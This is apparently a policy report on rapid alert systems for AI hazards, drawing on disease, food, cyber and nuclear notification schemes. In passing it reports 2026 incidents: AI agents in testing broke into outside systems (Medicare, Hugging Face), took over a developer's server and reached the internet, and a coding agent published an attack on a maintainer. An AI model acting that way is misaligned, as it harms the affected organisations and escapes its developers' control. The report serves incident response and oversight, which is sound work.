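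Recipients still have to review the 98 false alerts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that badly designed sharing burdens participants with "low-value noise", meaning information that lacks context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. It also advises institutions to build enough capacity to respond to the number of reports they expect. Two analysts might be able to handle 116 alerts spread over a year, but not if they all arrived in one week.

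### Measured false alarms in Ebola surveillance

Health authorities have run alert systems in which nearly every alert was false. During the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an alert unit in the Beni area took calls day and night. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* (Keita, Lucaccioni and colleagues, 2021) reports 194,768 alerts between August 2018 and June 2020. Investigators accepted 15.8% of them as suspected cases, and tests confirmed Ebola in 801, or about 0.4% of all alerts.

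The system could handle so many false alarms because checking was quick and cheap. Investigators started work on 97% of alerts within two hours, and the median time to reach the site was 11 minutes. Keita and colleagues put the cost at a minimum of $1.80 per alert and $438 per case found. The system had substantial delays at the start, when it received only 6 alerts a day, compared with a peak of 922 in March 2020. This suggests that many alerts need not slow a response that has enough staff. The unit's telephone operators also removed duplicates and ranked the alerts before sending anyone out.

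Investigators accepted 84.6% of the alerts that met the official definition of a suspected Ebola case and rejected 91.2% of those that didn't. Testing everyone wasn't feasible, so these figures measure how well investigators applied the definition, not how well they recognised Ebola.

In 2015, Sierra Leone trained more than 7,000 community health monitors to watch for signs of Ebola in their own villages. *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015* (Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues, 2016) reports that the monitors raised 12,126 alerts. Only 2% met a case definition, and 16 were confirmed cases. Those 16 made up 30% of all confirmed cases in the districts covered, so the monitors were a useful addition to the country's other surveillance. In Kambia district, the monitors took one to three days from first symptoms to find four patients with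 no known link to earlier cases. Other parts of the national system took five and seven days to find two more, but six patients are too few to prove that the monitors were faster.

The monitors had six defined triggers, such as two or more sick or dead people in one household, but they filed 95% of their alerts under "other". Ratnayake and colleagues suspect that some triggers were poorly chosen or that staff needed more training. The category was still valuable. In a closer study of Kambia, three of the five confirmed cases credited to the monitors came in as "other". Monitors elsewhere also found three clusters of measles, which the system had not been designed to detect. An AI alert form that accepted only listed events could miss the first example of a new kind of hazard, so alert forms should have an "other" box even if that brings in more false alarms.

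The share of true alerts depends heavily on how common the disease is. According to *The Ebola virus disease outbreak in Tonkolili district, Sierra Leone*, 10% of 4,550 alerts in the district between July 2014 and June 2015 were confirmed cases. That period included the height of the epidemic. Only about 0.1% of the village monitors' alerts were confirmed, but they worked mostly when cases were few. If the share of true alerts in an AI channel fell, the reason might be that hazards had become rarer rather than that senders had become careless.

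AI alerts will probably cost more to check than those in Beni. A hospital that has to search its servers for traces of an agent may need specialists for several days. Even in Sierra Leone, setting up the system and running it for seven months cost roughly $180 per alert, although the two studies counted costs differently.

### Alert fatigue among doctors

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less as alerts accumulate. Researchers have studied it mainly in hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about drug interactions or reminds them of recommended tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 1.2 million reminders sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was also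 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and responses to new reminders did not fade over the following months. The problem seems to be clutter and repetition more than general overwork or familiarity. But the study was observational, so it can't show that the extra reminders caused clinicians to ignore them.

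Other studies have found that doctors override most medication alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, reports that they override more than 90% of allergy alerts in current systems, and attributes this to alerts that aren't specific enough. In one emergency department, doctors overrode 63.8% of 102,887 medication alerts, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. They paid somewhat more attention when patients were sicker, overriding 57% of alerts for the most severely ill and 69% for the least ill. Many overrides are justified, but Ancker and colleagues note that some have led to serious harm, including deaths.

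These findings apply only loosely to AI hazards. In the New York study, software sent a typical clinician more than 4,000 reminders a year. People would write most hazard alerts and would probably send far fewer. The finding about repetition is the most useful. A developer that learns more about an event should update its existing alert under the same reference number, so that recipients don't mistake the update for a new event.

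### Staged notice, graded levels and stated confidence

Several reporting laws already use staged notice, which separates the warning from the explanation. The sender starts with a short message, adds findings in later ones, and uses the last to give the cause or withdraw the alert. Without a withdrawal, recipients may keep searching for an intruder that was never there. In the developer's calculation, a short first message reduces *c* and *k* because the company makes no claims about fault that it might have to retract.

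A first notice doesn't have to explain causes, so it largely avoids the Frontier Model Forum's objection that tight deadlines produce premature reports. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes keeping an incident under consideration while AI's role is uncertain and investigators gather evidence. It points out that countries can notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak before anyone has confirmed its cause.

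Sending notice in stages doesn't fully address the FMF's concern, because an early notice can also be wrong or, like OpenAI's email to Services Australia, unclear about what happened. The sender may leave out the cause but should clearly state what kind of event they think has occurred. A company under a tight deadline might also send an almost empty form to comply, so the first notice should give a date for the next one.

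With graded alert levels, recipients know how quickly to act. A channel could use three levels: read the alert within a week, search records the same day, and disconnect the affected system immediately. Without levels, someone who receives 116 alerts has to read them all to find the urgent ones. Senders may exaggerate a threat to get attention or understate it to avoid attention, so whoever runs the channel should compare the levels each sender assigns with how serious the threats turned out to be.

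Confidence needs a separate label from severity, because a hazard can be severe but unlikely, or minor but certain. Gomez and colleagues use high confidence for a known or observed link to AI, medium for a likely one and low for an unclear or disputed one. If the sender can give a percentage, that is more informative because recipients can apply their own thresholds. A hospital might search its servers at 10%, while a small museum waits for better evidence. Percentages can also reveal poor judgement over time, because about 20 of every 100 alerts marked "20%" should prove real.

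A first message that combined the three could be very short: "An agent in our tests may have reached your patient portal around 3 a.m. on Tuesday. We think this is 20% likely. Please check your logs today for the addresses below. We don't know whether it copied anything and will write again by 6 p.m. tomorrow."

### When to involve other countries

Gomez and colleagues designed their framework for deciding, at a later stage, whether an incident needs an international response. The team, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, reviewed AI laws and other industries' incident rules, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. Its flowchart applies the criteria in order and leads to one of three outcomes: "escalate" (international mobilisation), "alert" (offering other countries information or support) or "discard" (no international action).

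| Step | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | If not, discard; if confidence is low, keep the incident provisionally |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | If not, discard, though the framework proposes no exclusions |
| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Does a developer lack confirmed ability to stop or correct its system? | If any answer is yes, escalate immediately |
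| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Does containing the incident, or responding to its spread across borders, require international coordination? | If so, escalate |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | If so, escalate |
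| 8 | Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, through a failure that systems elsewhere may share? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

Step 3 doesn't require harm to have occurred, because a developer may see that someone has stolen a model without ever seeing what the thief does with it. The search in step 4 goes back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar way of using AI and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.

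In step 7, the assessor estimates *D*, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. Since the true value is rarely clear at first, the assessor starts with the worst value consistent with the first report and revises it as evidence arrives. Gomez and colleagues reason that a country that downgrades an incident too early may permanently lose chances to respond.

The team tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and on variations of them. Five were escalated:

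- the espionage campaign that used Claude;
- mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok;
- psychological harm among chatbot users;
- a Russian influence campaign;
- disinformation planted online for AI models to learn from.

Two cases led to alerts. In one, security researchers found that Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had exposed a database containing about 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was only level 2 or 3, but step 8 showed that malicious use could have raised it to level 4 or 5. In the other, a coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

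In one of the three discarded cases, Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, but nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved. The team discarded the case at step 1, although confirmed AI help with making the poison would have escalated it at step 3. The wording of the step 1 criterion seems to require keeping low-confidence cases provisionally. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status, and this case suggests that it does.

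The team also discarded the most severe incident in the set, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza. It treated military use as out of scope, even though step 2 excludes no field, and suggested a way to refer such cases elsewhere. It discarded another case in which OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user's violent conversations before he carried out a school shooting in Canada. The team reasoned that AI could have helped detect the danger but was not a cause of it.

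The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm and deepfakes. Neither case reached level 4 in any single category by the scale's measurable standards, and the scale made no allowance for child victims. Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for such harms and attribute the escalation to cross-border spread, but elsewhere they say the severity step caught the deepfakes once they had added the incidents together. Harm that continues indefinitely in many countries would also satisfy step 6 permanently, so they propose setting a normal range for such harm and escalating only when it exceeds that range.

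The results don't provide an error rate. The team chose the ten incidents partly to find difficult cases and judged them by criteria it had written, so independent assessors might disagree. Ten incidents are also too few to show how many false alarms the framework would produce.

The framework also predates the break-ins of summer 2026. On its own, the Medicare breach would probably have been discarded, because the harm was minor and confined to Australia. Step 4 could have linked it to the attack on Hugging Face, which began 22 days later and also involved OpenAI's agents. The two incidents together would have made a stronger case for international coordination, but nobody could have connected them until OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

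The flowchart leads to "alert" only after the assessor has considered severity, spread and irreversibility, which are often unknown when a first warning would be most useful. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, the team's summary, stresses that a trigger works only if the people applying it have the data they need at that point. Governments could use the eight steps to decide on a joint response, but a developer or institute should send its first warning before working through them.

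## What standing alert systems in other fields show

Governments already run standing alert systems for disease outbreaks, contaminated food, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents. In all four fields, officials often have to decide whether to warn others before they know how serious a threat is. Public health has by far the best data on how quickly threats are detected and reported, because many health ministries record when an outbreak began, when someone noticed it and when the authorities heard about it.

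### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries and have been in force since 2007. A version with amendments from 2014, 2022 and 2024 has applied to 182 of those countries since September 2025, according to the overview in WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *International Health Regulations (2005)* sets two time limits. National officials must be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours. If they decide it may be an international emergency, they have 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO. They then send further details, such as laboratory results and case numbers, as they become available. Each country must also have a contact point that WHO can reach at all times, and must confirm the contact details every year. By contrast, OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went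 to an inbox that staff opened once a day.

Officials decide what to notify with a chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always notifiable. For other events, including those "of unknown causes or sources", as the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* puts it, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
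- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require a report, so a country may have to notify WHO of an illness that nobody can identify and whose seriousness is unclear. If officials lack the information to complete the chart, they should still consult WHO and keep it informed.

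A similar chart would probably have caught the takeover of OpenAI's internal server, which the company's responders discovered on 5 July 2026. The takeover was unusual, and it could have spread to other organisations, since an agent had already reached the internet in May. Under the same time limits, a notice would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the chart on 175 past events. One investigator applied it using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The chart had flagged 44 of the 46 events they chose, but also 80 of the other 129, so only about 35% of the notices would have been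 justified.

Officials using their own judgement would probably send fewer false alarms than an investigator who applies the chart rigidly. Edelstein and colleagues considered the false alarms acceptable as long as countries sent few notices, because missing a real emergency would be much worse.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' later view in 96% of cases on trade and travel, and in 81% on international spread. On seriousness, the question most AI reporting laws depend on, they matched in only 50%, which is no better than chance.

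### How WHO verifies and relays reports

WHO must send all countries the information they need to respond to a risk, in confidence and as soon as possible. However, it generally can't share a country's report until, for example, WHO has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, or the country can't contain the outbreak. It must also consult the country first. These limits make it safer for a country to report early, since its neighbours won't immediately close their borders, but they can also delay a warning that the neighbours need.

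WHO can act on unofficial reports without waiting for a government to come forward. It can ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country must send an initial reply and whatever information it has within 24 hours. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 influenza reports from 2003 to July 2009 on WHO's channels and on ProMED-mail, an informal email list for disease news. ProMED-mail published them 4.09 days earlier on average, but individual cases ranged from 54 days earlier to 37 days later. The comparison uses publication dates, so WHO may have known about outbreaks before it published them, and much of the period predates the current Regulations.

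AI already has outside observers of this kind, such as the research lab Transluce, but no one has a duty to answer them. If an authority could send the traces these observers find to every large developer and require a first reply within 24 hours, an affected organisation might learn the next day whose agent had visited it. OpenAI and Anthropic took 18 days to answer the questions that the European Commission sent them on 6 November, though the Commission had asked for much more than a first reply.

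### The first weeks of COVID-19

Time limits for national governments do little if the news takes weeks to reach them. In early December 2019, several doctors in Wuhan saw cases of unexplained pneumonia. According to *COVID-19 and healthcare system in China*, China's reporting chain ran from hospitals through county, prefecture and provincial offices to the national level, with analysis along the way, and failed to alert the health authorities promptly.

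*Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* is more favourable. China notified WHO on 3 January 2020, when there were 27 known cases and no known deaths. In the 2003 SARS outbreak, it notified WHO three months after the first reported case, when 300 people were ill and five had died. The two accounts are compatible, because China notified WHO much sooner than in 2003 but still about a month after the doctors' first observations. The Regulations' 48-hour and 24-hour limits covered little of that month, because they apply to national officials who have already received a report.

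Early notice doesn't guarantee early action either. WHO learned of the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* cites later reviews suggesting that better preparation and a faster, coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths.

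### The 7-1-7 target

Since 2021, public health researchers have promoted a target for health systems to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. These actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, and informing the public.

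The target defines each date so that different countries can measure the same intervals. For a disease that is new to an area, emergence is the day the first patient fell ill. Detection is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system, and notification is the day an authority responsible for acting first heard of it.

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials reconstructed the dates from existing records, then met in workshops to check them and identify the causes of delays. Two later studies applied the same target in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025 (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*)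 and in Cambodia from January 2023 to July 2025 (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*).

| Study | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Responded in 7 days | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Cambodia | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |

The table can't be used to rank the countries. In the five-country study, officials chose serious events that represented their countries' risks and had usable records, whereas the Thai study included all recorded outbreaks that met national criteria. Officials in the five countries also assessed their own performance, which may have made the results look better.

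In the five countries, the median time to detection was six days, but the slowest case took 157 days. The median time to notification was less than a day, and the longest was 24 days. An earlier study of 296 outbreaks, *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, found medians of eight to nine days for detection and two to three for notification, depending on national income. Records often lacked key dates, so detection time could be calculated for only 62% of the outbreaks.

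Detection was therefore usually the longer stage, as it was in the AI cases of 2026. Hugging Face met the 7-1-7 detection target by noticing the attack on it within a few days, well before OpenAI did. Detection of the Medicare break-in, the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins missed the target by weeks.

### What caused missed targets

Workshop participants in the five countries identified 41 obstacles to detection, 32 to notification and 56 to response. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't recognise or suspect the disease (12 of 41). The most common obstacle to notification was that the people who detected the event didn't tell the right authority (7 of 32), followed by technical problems with electronic reporting (4). The most common obstacle to response was that teams lacked money or other resources (9 of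 56).

None of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met all three targets, while six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, did. Bochner and colleagues note that the slowest event types often needed coordination between sectors or between units of a health ministry.

A diarrhoea outbreak in a camp in Thailand went undetected for too long because aid workers used the wrong channels to contact local health staff. Officials responded with new rules for sharing data.

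Thailand also offers a partial test of strict deadlines, because its law requires officials to report 13 dangerous diseases, including Ebola and plague, within three hours. They reported 95% of these events within a day, compared with 73% of all events. The deadline may have helped, but staff are also more likely to be alert to these diseases and recognise their danger. The deadline did not improve detection, as only 71% of these events met the detection target, compared with 85% of all events.

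None of the outbreaks in Thai hotels, which made up about 3% of all events, met the full target. Watakulsin and colleagues found that weak coordination and delays in seeking care were important obstacles nationwide. Hotels may also fear losing guests, but the figures don't show whether that slowed reporting.

After Nigeria set up a fund that could quickly pay for outbreak investigations, its median response time fell from six days to two, according to Bochner and colleagues. AI authorities will need similar spare capacity if they want someone to investigate a warning at the weekend.

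### Contaminated eggs in Europe

The EU's Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) links national food authorities with the European Commission. Under the EU's General Food Law of 2002, a company must tell its national authority immediately if it has reason to believe that food it has sold may be harmful. The authority then notifies the Commission of any risk to human health, and the Commission passes the notice to every member of the network. If the risk is serious and may need rapid action in another country, the authority must notify the Commission within 48 hours of learning of it, and the Commission must relay the alert within another 24 hours.

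In 2017 this system was fully in place when eggs with traces of fipronil reached shops across Europe. Fipronil is an insecticide that EU law bans for animals raised for food, but a Dutch company had been using it to treat henhouses for mites. Belgium's agriculture minister, Denis Ducarme, gave his country's parliament a chronology in August 2017. A committee under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former Dutch justice minister, investigated the Dutch authorities' role and reported in June 2018. The main dates were:

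- November 2016: The Dutch food authority receives an anonymous tip about the use of fipronil in henhouses.
- 2 June 2017: Belgium's food agency learns that a test has found fipronil in eggs.
- 20 July: Belgium sends the first alert through RASFF.
- 26 July: The Netherlands sends its own notice.
- Early August: Supermarkets in several countries withdraw eggs from sale.

Belgium took 48 days to send an alert that the rules required within 48 hours if the risk was serious. Its food agency said it had suspected fraud and referred the case to prosecutors, whose investigation was confidential. The Dutch authority said in its defence that the tip it received had concerned henhouses and that it had no evidence of fipronil in eggs at the time. The Sorgdrager committee still criticised it for giving food safety too little weight when handling the tip.

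Contamination levels were mostly too low to endanger people who ate the eggs, so the Belgian agency could argue that the risk wasn't serious enough for an urgent alert. But other countries lost seven weeks in which they could have tested eggs and traced the supply. By September, affected eggs or egg products had been found in more than 40 countries.

The Belgian agency, like OpenAI in the Medicare case, kept quiet while it investigated. It did so despite a deadline, because it treated the fraud investigation as a reason for silence. An AI rule should therefore state that an internal or criminal investigation doesn't suspend the deadline. Prosecutors could ask the sender to leave out a suspect's name, but not the fact that a product or an agent may be dangerous.

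After the case, ministers agreed to connect RASFF with the separate channel authorities used for suspected fraud. Rules adopted in 2019 brought the two into a common information system.

### Cybersecurity reports in stages

Two EU laws require staged notice of cybersecurity problems. The NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors, such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers, to report significant incidents, meaning those that could severely disrupt their services, cause them heavy financial losses or do considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

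The national authority or response team should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and offer advice if the organisation asks. If the incident affects other member states, the authority or team also informs them and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

NIS2's failure so far has been in its adoption into national law. A directive takes effect only once each country has written it into its own legislation, which member states had to do by 17 October 2024. The following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not having fully done so. A hospital chain operating in several countries could therefore face the new reporting rules in one and older ones in another.

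The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies directly in every member state and covers manufacturers of hardware and software. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, over a year before its main product requirements (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Once manufacturers become aware of an actively exploited flaw in their product, or a severe incident that affects its security, they must report it (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). The duty includes products already on the market (Freshfields, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026*, 2026).

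itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a short guide, gives the same first two deadlines as NIS2, 24 and 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, so a company doesn't have to explain a flaw fully while it is still repairing it. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

Manufacturers send all this through one website, which ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes as a way to report once and reach the appropriate authorities. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the company chooses the relevant national response team. That team passes the report to its counterparts in the countries where the product is on sale. It can delay doing so if sharing the report would create a security risk, and the European Commission has adopted separate rules for such cases.

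The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) reporting platform opened on schedule, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). By early December it had been running for less than three months, and ENISA appears to have published no figures on how many reports arrived or how quickly.

The Act can cover an AI assistant or coding agent that a company sells for customers to install, just as it can cover other software products. It generally does not cover a model that people use only through a website, unless the model provides a function that a covered product needs. Models still in internal testing are not on the market, so the Act would not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report the break-ins of summer 2026.

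The Act's reporting duties might cover software that agents attack. If they had already applied in July, JFrog might have had 24 hours to send an early warning after OpenAI told it about the flaw in its server software. However, the Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as a malicious actor.

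### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, no general treaty obliged the Soviet government to warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

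Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, on 26 September 1986. A country must notify others "forthwith" if radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but must also notify the IAEA itself. The agency then informs its other members and any country that the release may affect. The notifying country sends further information as the situation develops.

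The Convention covers accidents in which a release is likely but hasn't happened, so it can trigger a warning before anyone abroad is at risk. But it sets no deadline in hours for that warning, and the country where the accident happened decides whether the release could matter to other countries.

That room for judgement became a problem in 2017. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across much of Europe measured ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that nuclear plants produce. No country reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the source was probably a nuclear site in the southern Urals, but Russia denied this. The levels were too low to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so even a country that knew it was responsible could have argued that the Convention didn't apply.

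Nuclear regulators also have an agreed severity scale from 1 to 7, which AI lacks. Yet Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 the day after the earthquake, raised it to level 5 six days later and reached level 7 only on 12 April. Waiting for the final rating before alerting other countries would have delayed the alert by a month.

### Which findings apply to AI

The table compares the four fields.

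| Field | Trigger | Time limit | Relay | Measured speed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Two of four questions answered "yes" | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | WHO informs other countries, with limits on notified information | 71% to 88% of events notified within a day in three studies | About a month between first signs of COVID-19 and notice to WHO |
| Food | Risk to human health | 48 hours for a serious risk | Commission informs all members within 24 hours | 48 days in the fipronil case | Belgium stayed silent during a fraud investigation |
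| Cybersecurity | Significant incident, or an exploited flaw | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report | Response teams inform other affected countries | No figures yet for the Cyber Resilience Act | 23 countries missed the NIS2 deadline |
| Nuclear power | Release that could matter to another country | "Forthwith" | IAEA informs its members and others at risk | Too few accidents for an average | No country reported the ruthenium release of 2017 |

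Contact points that can be reached at all hours and a duty to reply within 24 hours should work at least as well for AI as for health. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas WHO has to keep contacts in 196 countries. An authority could telephone all of those companies in an hour and test the numbers each month.

Experience with health and nuclear alerts is also a reason not to base the trigger on severity alone. Officials can usually tell quickly that an event is unusual and might spread, but its seriousness is hard to judge, even for diseases that doctors have studied for decades. AI has no accepted severity scale, so early ratings would probably be worse. The trigger will also need revision as the technology changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends mechanisms for adjusting such thresholds over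 time, and countries have amended the health regulations three times since 2014.

The fipronil case suggests keeping warnings separate from punishment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviewed nine safety-critical American industries and concluded that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because fear of fines discourages reports. It suggests a separate system for each. An AI authority could have one team receive and relay warnings and another investigate violations, with a rule that investigations can't delay warnings.

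AI developers could adopt the 7-1-7 definitions almost unchanged and record when each event began, when anyone first noticed it and when the authorities were told. But the success rates from health are a poor forecast for AI, because a developer that reports an escaped agent is usually admitting a mistake, while a nurse who reports measles is not. There are also so few developers that one company's habits could dominate the results. With ten incidents in a year, a single late notice would lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

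Commercial secrecy makes AI warnings harder to pass on than public health warnings, since WHO can describe a virus without revealing trade secrets. Removing a developer's name from a warning may not help when recipients can guess which of five companies sent it. Food alerts are a closer comparison because they often identify a company's product. They show that authorities can routinely circulate such information, although an egg producer has fewer trade secrets to protect than an AI developer.

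Food authorities can also trace a batch of eggs through invoices and remove it from shops. Nobody can trace every downloaded copy of an open-weight model this way, and the copies don't expire.

The greatest difference is that all these time limits are in hours or days, while an agent can break into a system in minutes. The Medicare break-in was over within an hour, so even a one-hour deadline would probably have been too slow. Only automatic controls on the developer's side could have stopped it. A 24-hour notice could still have helped Services Australia preserve its logs and change its security, and it would have given other organisations three weeks' warning before agents attacked Hugging Face.

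## Arguments for ad hoc notice and for a standing system

No country has run a rapid-alert system for AI hazards long enough to measure whether it works better than ad hoc notice. For now, the choice between them depends largely on the arguments for each and how well those arguments fit the cases of 2026.

### The case for a standing system

The argument runs as follows:

1. Part of the delay in warning others comes from deciding whether to tell anyone, and whom.
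2. Rules made beforehand remove those decisions.
3. Senders hesitate most when a threat is unclear.
4. A standing system therefore saves the most time on unclear threats.

Decisions about giving notice caused some of the delay in 2026, but usually less than half. In the Medicare case, they accounted for at least 29 days, about a third of the time between the break-in and OpenAI's email. Their share was much smaller in the other cases with known dates.

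The only decision a reporting rule removes completely is whom to tell. A company still has to decide whether an event meets the rule's trigger, and its lawyers may take just as long over that. But an authority can check later whether the event met a written trigger, while outsiders can't easily check whether a company without such a rule was right to think that silence served it best.

Agreeing on rules early also reduces a conflict of interest. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies invest too little in coordinating responses to failures because the benefits are spread widely while the costs are concentrated. The paper's proposed remedies include advance commitments and permanent venues for coordination. After an accident, the company whose agent escaped has a reason to delay its warning, but beforehand no company knows whether it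 will send the next warning or need it, so all of them have some reason to agree to prompt notice.

The premise that senders hesitate most over unclear threats is harder to establish. OpenAI told JFrog about an ordinary software flaw within a day, but took weeks to write to Services Australia because, by its own account, it wanted more facts. This fits the premise, but it also fits the explanation that companies hesitate over embarrassing news, since the flaw was in JFrog's product and OpenAI's own agent carried out the break-in. If embarrassment is the main cause, a standing system might save the most time on failures that are already clear.

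Besides these three premises, the conclusion requires that the reporting trigger cover unclear threats. Most AI reporting laws require notice only when there is serious harm or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so they would mainly speed up notice of events that are already clearly serious. The argument is strongest for a system that requires a message on reasonable suspicion, roughly as the International Health Regulations do.

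### Late detection, new hazards and abuse of the channel

One developer's alert can help another detect incidents sooner, although critics can fairly object that a reporting channel doesn't help the first developer notice what its own agents have done. Anthropic started searching only after OpenAI's public statement, and it found its three break-ins within about a day. If a warning from OpenAI on 5 July had prompted the same search the next day, Anthropic would probably have found them 17 days sooner.

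Another objection is that people write reporting triggers with past accidents in mind. California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face breach, although GovAI and others considered it important enough to need a thorough investigation. An "other" category would reduce this problem only if someone read the reports filed under it, and it would also produce more false alarms.

A well-known channel also attracts misuse. Companies that fear punishment for silence may report everything. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites the problems that CyberTipline, an American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material, has had managing its reports. Leaks could be worse, because a central file of newly found capabilities would help an attacker choose which models to steal. Someone could also impersonate a developer and frighten a hospital into disconnecting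 its systems.

Practical defences against all of these include calling back on a number agreed beforehand, limiting who can read a report, and giving known senders a digital signature. They reduce the risk without removing it. Ad hoc notice has similar weaknesses, since a hospital that gets an unexpected call from a stranger has even less to check it against.

### A coordinator for dual-use capabilities

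O’Brien and colleagues wrote their proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It covers dual-use capabilities, which could do serious harm but may also help defenders. A model that finds flaws in software is an example. The design borrows from cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw often tell those who can fix it before telling the public. A warning would go through five steps:

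1. A finder discovers evidence of the capability. The finder may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government institute.
2. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government, on a standard online form. The report identifies the model, describes the tests and their results, and lists current and planned safeguards. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which a thief could use to build a competing system.
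3. The coordinator sorts the reports by urgency and type of risk. Reports from developers, established evaluators and recognised experts could go to the front of the queue.
4. The coordinator sends each noteworthy report to a standing group of "defenders". The Department of Health and Human Services might lead the group on biological weapons, and CISA the one on hacking. Everyone in the group would receive the report at once.
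5. The defenders verify the finding and respond. A developer might restrict its model, for example, while agencies repair vulnerable infrastructure and companies that make DNA improve how they screen orders. The President and the National Security Council would hear of threats that could kill hundreds of people.

Some capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, are not clearly the responsibility of any government agency. The coordinator would handle these until it found a suitable agency.

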